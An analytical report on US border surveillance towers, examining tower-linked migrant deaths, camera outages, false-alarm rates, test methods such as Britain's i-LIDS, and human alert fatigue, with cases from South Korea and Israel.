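Border officials blame smugglers for migrants' deaths and argue that surveillance is necessary to find and save people, according to Context's *Surveillance tech makes U.S.-Mexico border even deadlier*. Smugglers do abandon people in the desert, and the Border Patrol rescues many of them. In fiscal 2023 it recorded more than 5,800 rescues, about eight for every death in its records. Towers presumably contributed to some of those rescues, but without a count of how many began with a tower alert, nobody can compare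 the lives the towers saved with the deaths they might have prevented but did not.

Officials who had overseen border security under the last four administrations told the journalists they believed that deaths near the virtual wall were rare or didn't happen. None could cite a government analysis. Former agents and officials said the likely reason is that when a body is found, CBP doesn't formally investigate whether the surveillance system should have detected the person.

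### Records that disappear after 30 days

Video from Anduril's towers is deleted after 30 days unless there is an open investigation, according to Uno TV, so even a willing investigator would often be too late to see it. The video had probably been deleted before anyone found the five skeletons in that April's records, but it would still have existed when the other three people were found. If the towers near Gómez Hernández followed the same rule, video from the day she died would also still have existed when someone collected her remains about two weeks later.

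The journalists want CBP to audit the deaths near its towers. Their sources told them that no such audit has ever been done, though CBP has had the means since at least 2015, according to Newsroom America. In theory CBP has a record of when each tower went up and when it was working. With that record alone, it could separate the deaths near working towers from those near broken ones, even where the video no longer exists. If CBP keeps the towers' event records for longer than 30 days, it could also check whether a tower had detected someone at the right place and time.

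They also call on CBP to fix how it tracks deaths, because GAO found that the agency had left many cases out of its records. Better tracking would also help outsiders, since the United States has no unified system for recording migrant deaths and CBP hasn't published its own data since 2023, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Border deaths persist even as fewer cross*. GAO reported in April 2025 that the Border Patrol had no method for judging whether its missing-migrant programme works.

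Both reforms are cheap compared with a tower. The most useful addition would be to automatically keep the video and alerts from every tower within range whenever someone finds human remains, so that they are still available when an investigator asks for them.

An audit of deaths would only explain failures. To estimate sensitivity, CBP could use the groups that agents often arrest well inland, after those groups have walked past one or more towers. If agents established the routes of 200 such groups and found an earlier alert for 170 of them, the towers along those routes would have detected about 85% of the groups. This estimate would be better than any now public, but it would probably be too high because it would leave out groups that got away altogether, which may be the hardest to see.

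Oversight has become less certain. In October 2025, DHS dissolved the office that supervised its major purchases, and officials told GAO that at least part of it was back by May 2026. One member of Congress has responded to the investigation by proposing to end the tower programme.

### Cameras out of service

An internal Border Patrol memo from early October 2024 said that nearly a third of the cameras in the agency's main surveillance system on the southern border, about 150 of 500, were not working, according to an NBC News report quoted by Reason. The cameras were on the older remote-video towers, so the memo doesn't give an outage rate for autonomous towers, but it provides the best available figure for how reliably a large part of the network worked.

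Reason traces part of the trouble to split responsibility for the cameras. The Border Patrol depends on them in places where it can't always have agents, but the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates civil aviation, holds the contracts for maintaining and repairing them. When a camera fails, the Border Patrol has to wait for an agency with other priorities to get it fixed.

Slow repairs can do as much damage as fragile equipment. If a camera works for an average time $U$ before it fails and then waits an average time $R$ for repair, its long-run availability is

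$$A = \frac{U}{U+R}$$

If each camera ran for a year between failures, an average repair time of about 156 days would leave 30% of cameras out at any moment. Halving the repair time to 78 days would raise availability from 70% to 82%. Doubling the time between failures would have the same effect but would probably cost much more. October 2024 may have been an unusually bad month, in which case the normal repair time is shorter than the 156-day estimate.

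Agents' interviews with *MIT Technology Review* suggest that this was not an isolated event. The agents said some cameras on the older towers were usually out of order, though Uno TV's account of the interviews gives no percentage.

GAO's 2026 finding that the existing towers have met CBP's availability requirement can be true despite these outages. A tower can meet the requirement in a test and deteriorate afterwards, and agencies sometimes leave out time spent waiting for parts or a contractor when they calculate availability. A tower with two cameras might also count as available when only one works. Without the threshold and the definition of availability, the finding is of little use to a station where a third of the screens are dark.

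A broken camera on an older tower is easy to notice because the picture disappears. The operator of an autonomous tower isn't watching the picture and expects to go hours without an alert. If the radar fails or the data link drops, the operator gets no alerts, just as when nobody is there. The tower needs to report its own faults as reliably as it reports people, and somebody has to read those reports. This will matter more as DHS adds artificial intelligence to older camera towers, since operators will presumably spend less time looking at pictures that might be frozen or blank.

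Outages also multiply the other losses. Suppose that 70% of towers are working, that a working tower can see half of the people in its nominal range, and that its detector finds 90% of those it can see. If these are unrelated, the chance of an alert for any one person is

$$0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 \approx 0.32$$

A perfect detector would raise the share of people detected to only 35%, whereas repairing every tower would raise it to 45%. The 70% comes from the memo about the older cameras, and the other numbers are invented. But if a similar share of equipment is out of service, CBP would detect more people by speeding up repairs than by buying better software.

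## How many alerts are false

False alarms, unlike misses, leave records, but the best public count from the US border is more than 20 years old. It covers buried ground sensors, which have no cameras or image recognition.

### The inspector general's count of 2005

The count of false alerts appears in the DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Review of Remote Surveillance Technology Along U.S. Land Borders* (2005). At the time, the Border Patrol had more than 11,000 sensors in the ground along the Canadian and Mexican borders. Most detected vibration or magnetic disturbance, and none could tell a person from a cow or a passing truck. Each alert automatically opened an electronic ticket. A dispatcher then radioed an agent, who went to look and reported the cause.

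The office collected every ticket from six Border Patrol sectors, three on each border, for five 24-hour periods in April and May 2005. Sensors triggered 31,787 of the 32,741 tickets. The rest came from camera operators or reports by agents, citizens and other agencies.

| Source of the ticket | Tickets | Ended in arrest | People detected but not arrested | Known false alarm | Cause never established |
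|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground sensors, southwest | 29,710 | 252 (under 1%) | 3% | 34% | 62% |
| Camera operators, southwest | 155 | 89 (57%) | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Other reports, southwest | 780 | 382 (49%) | 4% | 40% | 7% |
| Ground sensors, north | 2,077 | 5 (under 1%) | under 1% | 92% | 7% |

The inspector general's term "false alarm" includes what this report calls nuisance alerts, such as those set off by local traffic.

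The review is best known for stating that "more than 90 percent" of responses to sensor alerts were false alarms. That figure covers only alerts with a known cause, which made up 38% of alerts in the southwest. Of these known causes, 90% were things like animals, trains and local traffic, and another 2% were weather, repairs or faulty sensors. The other 8% were people crossing illegally, and agents arrested someone in about a quarter of those cases.

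In the average southwest sector, a sensor went off every 44 seconds, so it isn't surprising that most alerts went unexplained. Often the dispatcher couldn't pass the alert on in time, no agent was free, or the agent arrived too late. People crossing the border caused between about 4% of all southwest alerts, if none of the unexplained ones came from them, and about 66%, if all of them did.

The inspector general assumed that the unexplained alerts resembled the explained ones. This is a sensible guess, but it could be wrong in either direction. Crossings may have been more common among the unexplained alerts, because people walk on before a late agent arrives, while cattle often stay. But they may have been less common, because a dispatcher with too few agents would presumably send them first to the alerts that looked most like people.

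The northern figures are more reliable because agents found the cause of 93% of the alerts. People crossing illegally accounted for less than 2% of the explained alerts there, compared with 8% in the southwest. The sensors were of the same kind, but far fewer people crossed in the north, so the lower share is roughly what one would expect from the base rate. Differences in wildlife, soil and sensor settings may also have contributed.

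Camera operators seem to have done far better than sensors, since 98% of their tickets involved people crossing. The DHS Office of Inspector General warned that this comparison can mislead. Operators opened tickets by hand after seeing something suspicious, so they had already excluded cows. Crossings that nobody was watching on a screen produced no ticket. The three sectors together averaged 31 camera tickets a day, against nearly 6,000 from sensors. Despite their high precision, the operators' sensitivity was probably very low.

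An autonomous tower should have far fewer false alarms than a ground sensor because software checks a picture before each alert. A good detector would remove most of the alerts caused by animals but keep those caused by local traffic. The review doesn't give separate totals for the two, so the 2005 figures can't show how many fewer false alarms to expect.

The Border Patrol's ticket system had separate codes for animals, agents and local traffic, but sectors used them inconsistently. One southwest sector filed 10,252 sensor tickets as "unidentified" and three as "not available", while another filed 7,503 as "not available" and none as "unidentified". No sector official reported analysing how accurate the alerts were.

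A count of alerts also doesn't show how many things caused them. North (2022), in *‘Damn, It’s That Cow Again.’*, recalls watching agents monitor ground sensors at the Mexican border decades ago. Something kept setting off the middle of three sensors. A person walking north would have triggered all three in order, so one agent concluded that it was a grazing cow he had dealt with before. A single cow can therefore cause a whole night of false alarms, and an experienced agent may dismiss them all without leaving the desk.

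### No published rate for today's towers

No false-alarm rate for a current border tower has turned up in GAO's audits, the suppliers' announcements or press coverage. None of the three key requirements that GAO lists for CBP's tower programme (detection, availability and data transmission) is specifically about false alarms. The detection requirement may include a limit on them, but GAO gives only its heading.

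FedScoop reported that four vendors had passed an autonomy test, but CBP has not published error rates from it. GDIT told Washington Technology that its models can distinguish a cow from a person, but did not say how often they get it wrong. According to GDIT's press release about its certification, the 2025 budget law requires software that can "accurately detect, identify, classify and track" items, but the requirement sets no numerical standard for accuracy.

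Buyers of military radar usually specify both a detection rate and a false alarm rate. Doerry (2011), in *Some comments on GMTI false alarm rate*, describes a typical specification for radar that detects moving objects on the ground. The radar must detect about 85% of targets and may raise about 0.1 false alarms per second. That would be about 8,640 false alarms a day, which is why a camera should check the radar's detections before anyone gets an alert. A border tower's radar may have a very different rate.

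Doerry adds that such radars traditionally adjust their own thresholds to keep the false-alarm rate constant. This protects the operator from a flood of alerts on a windy night, but the higher threshold also makes the radar miss more people. A supplier could therefore quote a low false-alarm rate that holds in all weather without mentioning the loss of sensitivity.

The academic tests described earlier are of limited help. In one of them, a standard detector made 0.14 false detections per thermal image. At that rate, the example camera from the same section would produce about 6,000 false detections a day if it checked 330 positions every 11 minutes. No station could use such a tower, so the towers in service almost certainly do much better. Towers can reduce false alerts by using radar to aim the camera, or by requiring an object to persist over several images before sending an alert.

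### Why a good detector can give mostly false alerts

These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a tower examines 2,000 moving objects a day. Four are people crossing illegally, and the rest are animals and blowing brush. The detector has a sensitivity of 95%, so it gives an average of 3.8 correct alerts a day. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 20 of the other 1,996 objects, so only about 16% of its alerts are correct.

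| Crossings a day | False-positive rate | Correct alerts a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1% | 3.8 | 20 | 16% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 3.8 | 2 | 66% |
| 0.4 | 1% | 0.38 | 20 | 2% |
| 0.4 | 0.1% | 0.38 | 2 | 16% |

The third row shows the original tower after crossings have fallen tenfold. The software is unchanged, but the operator now gets about 53 false alarms for every correct alert, and a correct alert comes only once every two or three days. In the last row, the supplier has cut the false-positive rate by 90%, and precision has returned to its original level. An agency that tracked only precision would not see that the software had improved.

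The Los Angeles Times reported in July 2026 that border crossings were at their lowest in decades. Arrests in the Tucson sector fell 96% between 2024 and 2026. If crossings past the example tower fell that much, its precision would drop from 16% to 0.8%. The number of people trying to hide rather than surrender probably fell less. But the number of deer and cattle doesn't depend on immigration policy, so almost all the alerts from a tower that was tolerable in 2024 may now be false.

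Eight hundred towers like the one in the first row would give about 16,000 false alarms a day, or one about every five seconds. The figure is an illustration, not an estimate for CBP's 803 towers, because many of them don't have detectors and the real false-positive rate could be far above or below 1%. It shows that a seemingly small error rate can produce a lot of work. At 0.4 crossings a day, half of the alerts would be correct only if the false-positive rate were about 0.02%, or one mistake in roughly 5,000 objects.

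Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, almost completely hides the false alerts. The detector in the first row correctly flags 3.8 of the four people and correctly ignores about 1,976 of the 1,996 animals and bushes, so its accuracy is 99.0%. A tower that was switched off would score higher, at 99.8%. If each silence counts as a decision, it would be right about all 1,996 animals and bushes and wrong only about the four people.

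Suppliers may also use "accuracy" to mean the share of detected objects that get the right label. That figure excludes everyone the detector missed. Before relying on any accuracy claim, a buyer should ask for the sensitivity and the number of false alarms per tower per day, both measured at the same threshold.

### Alerts for people who live and work there

Even perfect image recognition would not eliminate nuisance alerts. If 200 of the example tower's 2,000 daily objects were residents, ranch vehicles, hikers and Border Patrol agents, a detector that made no mistakes would give 204 alerts a day. Only four of them, or 2%, would be for people crossing illegally. If crossings fell tenfold, the share would be 0.2%. The detector's precision would be 100% in both cases, because every alert would be for a real person or vehicle.

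The 2005 figures suggest that this is a real difficulty. In the southwest, 40% of the 780 "other reports" were false alarms. These reports came from agents, citizens and other agencies, most of whom had presumably seen the people or vehicles they reported. They could surely tell a person from an animal in most cases, but they often misjudged what the person was doing there, which is also what image recognition is worst at.

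Nuisance alerts should be most common where people live close to the border. Nayda Alvarez, whose family owns land along the Rio Grande in Texas, told the Los Angeles Times that she had spotted a tower about a quarter of a mile (400 metres) from her house. A standard autonomous tower at that distance could easily detect anyone in her yard. Four people who each went outside five times a day would set off 20 nuisance alerts, as many as all the false alarms in the first row of the table. On a road, one car a minute for 12 hours would set off 720.

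If CBP sets a tower to skip a road, a smuggler who uses it won't set off an alert, and smugglers may work out which places the towers don't cover. Skipping an area only at certain hours would leave a smaller gap. CBP could also feed its agents' positions into the software so that agents don't set off alerts, but the positions would have to be reliable, because one that is a few minutes out of date could hide a group walking where the agent used to be.

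Software could also rank people by their behaviour, for example by placing someone who walks north from the river at 3 a.m. above someone who drives along a fence at noon. That would probably help, but it means guessing a person's purpose from their movements. A rancher looking for a lost calf at night would rank above a smuggler driving an ordinary pickup at noon.

CBP's planned coastal towers will have a similar problem with boats. Most boats out on a sunny weekend belong to people who are fishing or sailing, and a detector that recognises every boat correctly will send an alert for each of them unless it has another way to choose which ones to report.

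### The British i-LIDS test

Britain has had a public method for scoring automatic video detectors, known as i-LIDS, since the 2000s. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, filmed a library of test footage and explained the rules in *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems* (2011). The scenario closest to border surveillance is the "sterile zone", a strip between two security fences where any person should set off an alarm.

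Actors walk, run, crawl, roll and drag themselves across the zone. The footage covers day and night and different weather, and the Home Office logged possible causes of false alarms, such as foxes, rabbits, squirrels, insects on the lens and shadows through the fence. Later recordings from thermal and infrared cameras add swimmers and boats, which would be useful to a buyer of coastal towers.

Manufacturers could use two sets of footage to develop and check their software. The Home Office kept a third set private for the official test. A system had ten seconds from the start of an event to raise an alarm. Any later alarm counted as false, though the testers logged at most one false alarm every five seconds. If two events happened together, the system had to raise an alarm for each.

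The score combines precision $p$ with sensitivity, which the Home Office calls recall, $r$:

$$F = \frac{(\alpha+1)\,r\,p}{r+\alpha\,p}$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much sensitivity counts relative to precision. For the sterile zone, $\alpha$ is 0.65 if the system alerts a person in real time and 75 if it only triggers a recording for later review. A false alarm is a minor nuisance in a recording but takes up an operator's time in a live system.

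The example tower, with 95% sensitivity and 16% precision, would score 0.24 as a live alert system and 0.89 as a recording trigger. Manufacturers needed 0.7 to enter the official test, so the tower would qualify only as a recording trigger. Cutting its false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise its live-alert score to 0.75. The Home Office set the test's pass marks considerably higher than the entry threshold and kept them secret.

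Because the score counts both misses and false alarms, a tower can't pass by sending alerts for everything or for nothing. But the score depends on precision, which depends on how many events the testers stage. Suppose the example tower had 20 false alarms in a 24-hour test in which actors staged 200 crossings. It would detect 190, its precision would be 90%, and its live score would be 0.92. On a real border with four crossings a day, the same tower would score 0.24. An agency that uses this method should therefore publish the score together with the raw numbers of detections, misses and false alarms and the hours of footage.

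The sterile zone is also easier to monitor than a border. Nobody has a legitimate reason to be between the fences, so there are no nuisance alerts to score. The cameras don't move, and manufacturers could tune their systems to each view in advance, whereas detectors often do worse in unfamiliar locations. Recorded footage can't test whether a radar detects someone or whether the camera turns to the right place.

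Video quality may matter too. In *Investigation of the performance of video analytics systems with compressed video*, Mahendrarajah (2011) points out that manufacturers earned their i-LIDS approvals on uncompressed video. Compression discards detail, so a system that analyses video compressed for a poor data link might do worse than its approval implies. This should be less of a problem for towers that run the detector on board.

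The Home Office has since withdrawn the *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems (i-LIDS) user guide*. According to its web page, the Home Office stopped distributing the footage in November 2014, while BRE, a British testing organisation, continued to offer sterile-zone evaluations. The footage predates modern detectors, but the scoring rules would work just as well with new recordings from Arizona or the Great Lakes.

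### Counting both errors in the field

A field test has to cover the parts of the tower that can't be tested with recorded footage. It needs data from staged events to measure misses, which are rare, and data from ordinary days to measure false alarms.

To measure misses, testers would have role players with satellite trackers cross at random times that neither the operators nor the supplier knew in advance. Waiting for real crossings would take too long, because at 0.4 a day, 100 of them would take about 250 days. The role players should vary their distance, clothing and way of moving, and some should crawl or lie still, as the i-LIDS actors do. The testers could then report sensitivity for each distance, since a few easily detected walks could raise a single average.

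To measure false alarms, testers would run the tower normally for several weeks in each season while reviewers checked the stored images behind every alert. A tower with 20 false alarms a day would produce 600 in a month. If these were independent, the margin of error on the daily rate would be about 8%. But false alarms tend to cluster, as with the cow that kept setting off one sensor, so one windy week could distort the month's results. Testers should therefore compare whole days and sites instead of treating each alert as independent.

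The reviewers would sort the alerts into crossings, other people and vehicles, animals, nothing visible, and unknown. They should publish the number of unknowns separately. The 2005 review could report its 62% figure because dispatchers had recorded which alerts were never explained. Leaving out those alerts would have made the southwest figures look far more certain than they were.

With these results, each station could work out what to expect from its own traffic. If $s$ is the tower's sensitivity, $c$ the number of crossings a day, $F$ the false alarms a day and $N$ the nuisance alerts a day, then

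$$\text{share of alerts worth acting on} = \frac{s\,c}{s\,c+F+N}$$

If a station has two crossings a day, and its tower detects 90% of crossings but also produces five false alarms and 30 nuisance alerts a day, about 5% of its alerts would be worth acting on. Removing every false alarm would raise this only to about 6%, so the station would do better to reduce nuisance alerts than to buy a new detector.

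The testers also need to fix the software version, the alert threshold and the areas the system skips before they start. Otherwise a supplier could lower the threshold for the staged crossings and raise it for the ordinary days, and get a good result on both. GAO reviewed CBP's plans for ten SBInet test events and found that only two included quality-assurance procedures for changing the plan during the test, and none adequately described the risks.

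## What false alerts do to the people who receive them

A tower can pass every test described so far and still fail because its operator has stopped taking the alerts seriously. Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied people who wait for rare signals, and they have found that attention fades during a long watch. People also answer fewer alarms once many have proved false, which is the core of alert fatigue. They overlook targets that seldom appear, even when looking straight at them. They also tend to accept what a machine reports, or to stop looking when it reports nothing, a habit known as automation bias.

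These effects are easy to confuse, and a remedy for one can make another worse. Removing false alarms makes an operator more willing to act on an alert, but also more willing to assume that no one is there when the tower sends no alert.

### Attention during a long watch

In 1943 the British air force wanted to know why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied their working conditions and built a laboratory version of the job. Observers watched a clock hand move around a plain white background for up to two hours and had to report its occasional double jumps (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*).

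Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies. Many later experiments found the same pattern. The decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15 minutes.

People who plan surveillance repeat a claim that someone who watches one video for more than 12 minutes can miss up to 45% of the movement in it, and up to 95% after 22 minutes. The claim appears in *차세대 해안경계시스템에 관한 연구* (이, 신 and 차, 2022), a study of South Korea's coastal surveillance written mainly by army authors, which cites a master's thesis for it. It is hard to believe, because it would make almost every camera operator useless within half an hour, and Mackworth's observers did much better over two hours.

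Researchers still disagree about what causes the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews about 75 years of experiments and describes three possibilities. Observers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, they may become more reluctant to report a doubtful signal, or they may stop attending to the display for a while. Hemmerich and colleagues note that the latest studies of this kind support reluctance and lapses of attention better than a loss of perception. A border agency's instruction to report doubtful sightings might help a reluctant operator, but not one whose attention has lapsed.

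Mackworth's result supports the case for autonomous towers, at least compared with the older ones. The chapter reports that people detect fewer signals when they have to inspect more background events. Nearly everything an operator inspects in raw video is background. The chapter also reports that people notice sounds better than sights, and do better still when they get both. CBP's autonomous towers send audible and visual alerts, so the operator doesn't have to be looking at the right part of the screen at the right moment, although she still has to be ready to look properly when an alert comes.

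### Crying wolf

Researchers who study alarms distinguish two kinds of trust. *Compliance* is the tendency to act when an alert sounds, and *reliance* is the tendency to assume that all is well when none does. In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance by giving an operator reason to doubt alerts, while misses should reduce reliance by giving her reason to doubt silence.

In 1995, James Bliss and colleagues tested how often people responded to alarms of differing reliability. About 90% of the participants answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, so if half were true, they answered about half. This strategy works badly when the alarms all look alike. In the previous section's example, a tower with a precision of 16% gave about 24 alerts a day, four of them correct. An operator who opened 16% of the alerts at random would see only 16% of the people the tower had detected.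 If she had time, she would do better to open them all.

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) asked whether false alarms are worse than misses. Their participants did a tracking task while an automated aid monitored a system for faults. An aid prone to false alarms made people less likely to act on its alerts and less likely to trust it when it gave no alert. An aid prone to misses affected only their trust when it gave no alert. False alarms therefore did broader harm, presumably because people who keep hearing them decide that the whole device is poor.

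A simulation of drone flights came closer to a tower operator's job. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, gave participants a ground surveillance task while they flew a mission, and measured where they looked. One group had no automatic monitor for the aircraft's systems and another had a perfect one. Two more had monitors that were 60% reliable, one with a low threshold that caused false alerts and the other with a high threshold that caused misses. The results broadly fitted the distinction between compliance and reliance.

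The effects of misses and false alarms aren't completely separate. In some experiments, misses also made people slightly less willing to act on alerts. A later experiment, *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014), found, as Dixon and colleagues had, that the false-alarm rate affects both how people respond to alerts and the precautions they take when there are none.

### When ignoring an alert makes sense

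An operator who ignores alerts may be lazy or tired, but she may also have judged correctly that most of them aren't worth her time. If $p$ is the chance that an alert is correct, $V$ is the value of finding a real crossing and $C$ is the cost of responding, a response is worthwhile only when

$$p > \frac{C}{V}$$

Suppose each response sends two agents on a one-hour trip, and the station would spend at most 40 agent-hours to find one crossing. Trips are then worthwhile if at least 5% of alerts are correct. At a precision of 16%, the station should send agents to every alert if it has enough of them. If crossings fall by 96% and precision drops to 0.8%, it should not send agents to most alerts unless other evidence suggests a person is there.

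Looking at the picture, unlike sending agents, takes little time. At 20 seconds an alert and a precision of 0.8%, an operator would spend about 42 minutes looking at pictures for each real crossing, which almost any station would accept. A station therefore has good reason to stop sending agents to every alert long before its operators should stop opening them.

Operators may stop opening alerts anyway, because their incentives differ from the agency's. The operator has to check each alert, and presumably hears the complaints when agents drive out and find a deer. If she ignores a correct alert and the person walks on, probably nobody will find out. An agency that wants every alert opened has to make alerts easy to open and be able to tell when operators aren't opening them.

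Low precision should also change how an operator interprets a doubtful image. Suppose the tower is 20 times more likely to record a particular blurred shape when a person is there than when an animal is. In a busy year, when 16% of alerts are correct, the chance that the shape is a person is about 79%, which justifies a trip. In a quiet year, when only 0.8% are correct, the chance is about 14%, which perhaps justifies only a second look. An operator who has learned from experience to discount such images isn't being careless, but she will dismiss more of the people who appear as blurred shapes.

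### Targets that hardly ever appear

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people miss more targets in a visual search when targets are rare. Participants searching artificial baggage images missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Each image stayed visible until the searcher answered, unlike the signals in Mackworth's study, which disappeared in a moment.

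Experience doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and American airport screeners. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. The 95% figure is too high for rarity alone to explain, and hidden weapons are also hard to see.

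There are several explanations for why people miss rare targets. People who answer "nothing there" a hundred times in a row may begin to give that answer automatically, a habit that *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes as a motor response bias. In the newest study, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the misses to mind wandering. They had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and tracked how often the participants' minds wandered.

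A good detector should reduce this problem. Of the 2,000 objects the example tower examined each day, only four, or 0.2%, were people crossing. People crossing made up 16% of the alerts the operator saw, a share about 80 times as high. The laboratory results suggest she would miss fewer crossings than if she had to judge every object herself.

The benefit shrinks when crossings fall. At a precision of 0.8%, correct alerts are about as rare as the rarest targets in Wolfe's experiment. If the operator wrongly dismissed 30% of correct alerts, a tower's effective sensitivity would fall from 95% to about 67%. This is only an illustration, because a person on bare ground may be easier to recognise than a weapon in a suitcase. But any test that ends when the tower sends its alert will not measure this loss.

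### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the software, is the opposite problem from alert fatigue. It leads operators to follow wrong alerts, for instance by sending agents after a cow labelled as a person (an error of *commission*), and to overlook people when the software gives no alert (an error of *omission*). In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that beginners, experts and teams all make these errors, and that training and instructions don't prevent the bias. Complacency, a closely related problem, appeared mainly when people had other work competing for their attention. CBP's northern specialists work under those conditions, answering radios and writing reports while they watch the feeds.

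Parasuraman and Robert Molloy had tested this in a 1996 experiment. Participants in a flight simulation had to steer, manage fuel and watch an automated engine monitor, which failed only once. They were worse at detecting this failure than at detecting the same engine faults when they monitored the engine manually. More of them caught it in the first ten minutes of a 30-minute session than in the last ten. A tower operator whose radar stops working at 3 a.m. has the same task, but the shift is longer and periods without alerts are normal.

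Fewer false alarms can make the remaining misses harder to catch. An operator who distrusts a tower may keep checking the raw video, but one who has had a month of accurate alerts has little reason to. Suppose a tower detects 90% of people, and a suspicious operator spots 30% of those it misses. Together they find 93%. An update then removes most false alarms and raises the tower's detection rate to 92%. The operator now trusts the tower and spots only 5% of the people it misses. Together they find 92.4%, slightly fewer than before the update.

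The example depends on the operator having raw video and time to watch it. If a tower sends only selected images, she can't look for people it missed, so she can't become less careful about looking. In that case the agency loses nothing by cutting false alarms, unless it does so by raising the threshold so far that the tower misses more people. Some suppliers will be tempted to do that, because operators complain about false alarms but not about people they never knew were there.

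### South Korea's missed crossings

The South Korean military has published unusually detailed findings about people who got past its guards. The border with North Korea has cameras, thermal devices and alarms, and a successful crossing is a national scandal, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff investigate and report within days. The study by army authors lists four failures on the coast between 2019 and 2021. In all four, a sensor detected the target but the person on watch did not recognise it. The other two cases in the study's table occurred on a river and on the land border.

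| Crossing | What the sensors registered | What the guards did |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019, boat at Samcheok | Radar, once | Did not recognise it as a boat |
| April 2020, illegal landing at Taean | Radar, three times | Did not recognise it |
| May 2020, illegal landing at Taean | Radar six times, cameras four times, thermal devices three times | Did not recognise it |
| July 2020, man swimming north from Ganghwa | Cameras five times, thermal devices twice | Took him for floating debris |
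| February 2021, man swimming south to Goseong | Cameras ten times, with two alarms | Ignored one alarm and missed the other |
| January 2022, man climbing the fence to go north | Cameras five times, with an alarm | Went to the fence and found no trace of him |

The army paper infers that the equipment works and that the weak point is the person watching. It adds that the response went well in four other cases where someone did notice a suspicious boat. But its cases come from press reports, which can't be used to calculate a miss rate because someone who got past both the sensors and the guards would probably not appear in the news.

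Of the six, the July 2020 case looks most like a rare target overlooked while in view. Asia Economy's *Captured 7 Times on Military Surveillance Equipment During Defection to North Korea* reports that cameras and thermal devices followed the man from when he entered the river until he reached the North. Debris is far more common in a river than a defector, so it was the sensible guess for any one image, but seven images of the same object should perhaps have prompted a second look.

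### The two alarms of February 2021

The inquiry into a North Korean defector's crossing to the South on 16 February 2021 gives the clearest account of guards not acting on alarms. The man came ashore in a diving suit at about 1:05 a.m. Coastal cameras caught him five times over the next 33 minutes, and the system sounded two alarms. According to KPBS's *North Korea Defector Swims To South, Evading Border Guards For 6 Hours* (2021), the soldier in charge of coastal surveillance was adjusting the computer system when one alarm went off, and he ignored it because he thought it was an error. Another soldier missed the other alarm because he was on a work-related phone call.

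Nearly three hours later, more cameras recorded the man three times as he walked south, but no alarm sounded and nobody noticed, according to The Korea Times' *North Korean man caught on CCTV cameras 10 times* (2021). A guard saw him on a checkpoint camera at 4:16 a.m. The report took another half hour to reach the relevant unit and its commander, according to Daum News' *Cameras caught visitor from North, soldiers took longer*. Soldiers caught him at 7:27 a.m.

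Some evidence supports calling this alert fatigue. The system was meant to sound an alarm for anything that moved in front of a camera, according to The Korea Times' *North Korean man caught on CCTV cameras* (2021). On a beach, that must include many birds and waves. Yang, a military correspondent for Asia Economy, reports that inspectors who visited the division afterwards found that its ageing equipment gave frequent false alarms. A soldier who hears false alarms every night will readily assume that the next one is false too.

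But the published findings don't say that this is why he ignored it. He also had a more immediate reason, since he was adjusting the system and could easily have thought he had set off the alarm himself. The soldier on the phone was distracted, which can happen even with a perfect alarm. Guards may have missed the three later images because they relied on the alarm and studied the screen less when it was silent, or equally because they had too many screens. Nobody measured how much these men trusted the system.

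The Joint Chiefs blamed service members who had failed to follow procedures, and promised tighter discipline. Laboratory evidence gives little reason to expect much from that. In Mackworth's experiments, as Klein and Feltmate recount, urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect. The Defence Ministry's decision to give the division an AI-based surveillance system, starting with a trial in 2021, was more promising. Officials said the system would greatly reduce false alarms. If it did, the guards would have had more reason to answer each alarm and to trust the system when it was silent.

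### A response that still failed

On 1 January 2022, guards responded to an alarm, which their predecessors had not done. It sounded at 6:36 p.m. as a man climbed the fence, and a team of six soldiers (six units in another account) went to check, according to The Independent's *S. Korea military apologizes for defector's border crossing* (2022). They found no sign of him. Staff then searched the recorded video, but its clock was wrong, so they looked at the wrong part.

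Daum News' *N. Korean man redefected unnoticed although military cameras spotted him 5 times* adds that the footage was blurry and that the man had crossed behind a guard post. A thermal device detected him again at 9:17 p.m. Officers assumed he was a North Korean coming south and didn't establish until 10:49 p.m. that he had gone north.

Alert fatigue doesn't explain this case, because the guards answered the alarm. The danger was in recording an alarm for a real person as false because six soldiers had walked to the fence and found nothing. That makes the next alarm from the same stretch of fence seem less credible, although the system was right. If an agency counts every fruitless trip as a false alarm, its staff will learn to distrust equipment that works.

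The officers also had a statistical reason to assume, wrongly, that he was heading south. About 34,000 North Koreans have moved to the South since the late 1990s, while South Korean records show about 30 going back in the ten years before the incident, so someone in the border zone is far more likely to be coming south. The assumption was reasonable at 9:17 p.m., but they needed a quick way to test it, such as checking which side of the fence the earlier alarm had come from.

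### Warnings dismissed in Israel

Before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the failure was further up the chain of command. Soldiers at the Nahal Oz base, most of them young women, watched the Gaza fence through remote cameras and had reported unusual training near it in the preceding months. Survivors and bereaved families say senior officers dismissed these reports. The Israeli army concluded in its own inquiry, published in February 2025, that it had long misjudged Hamas's intentions.

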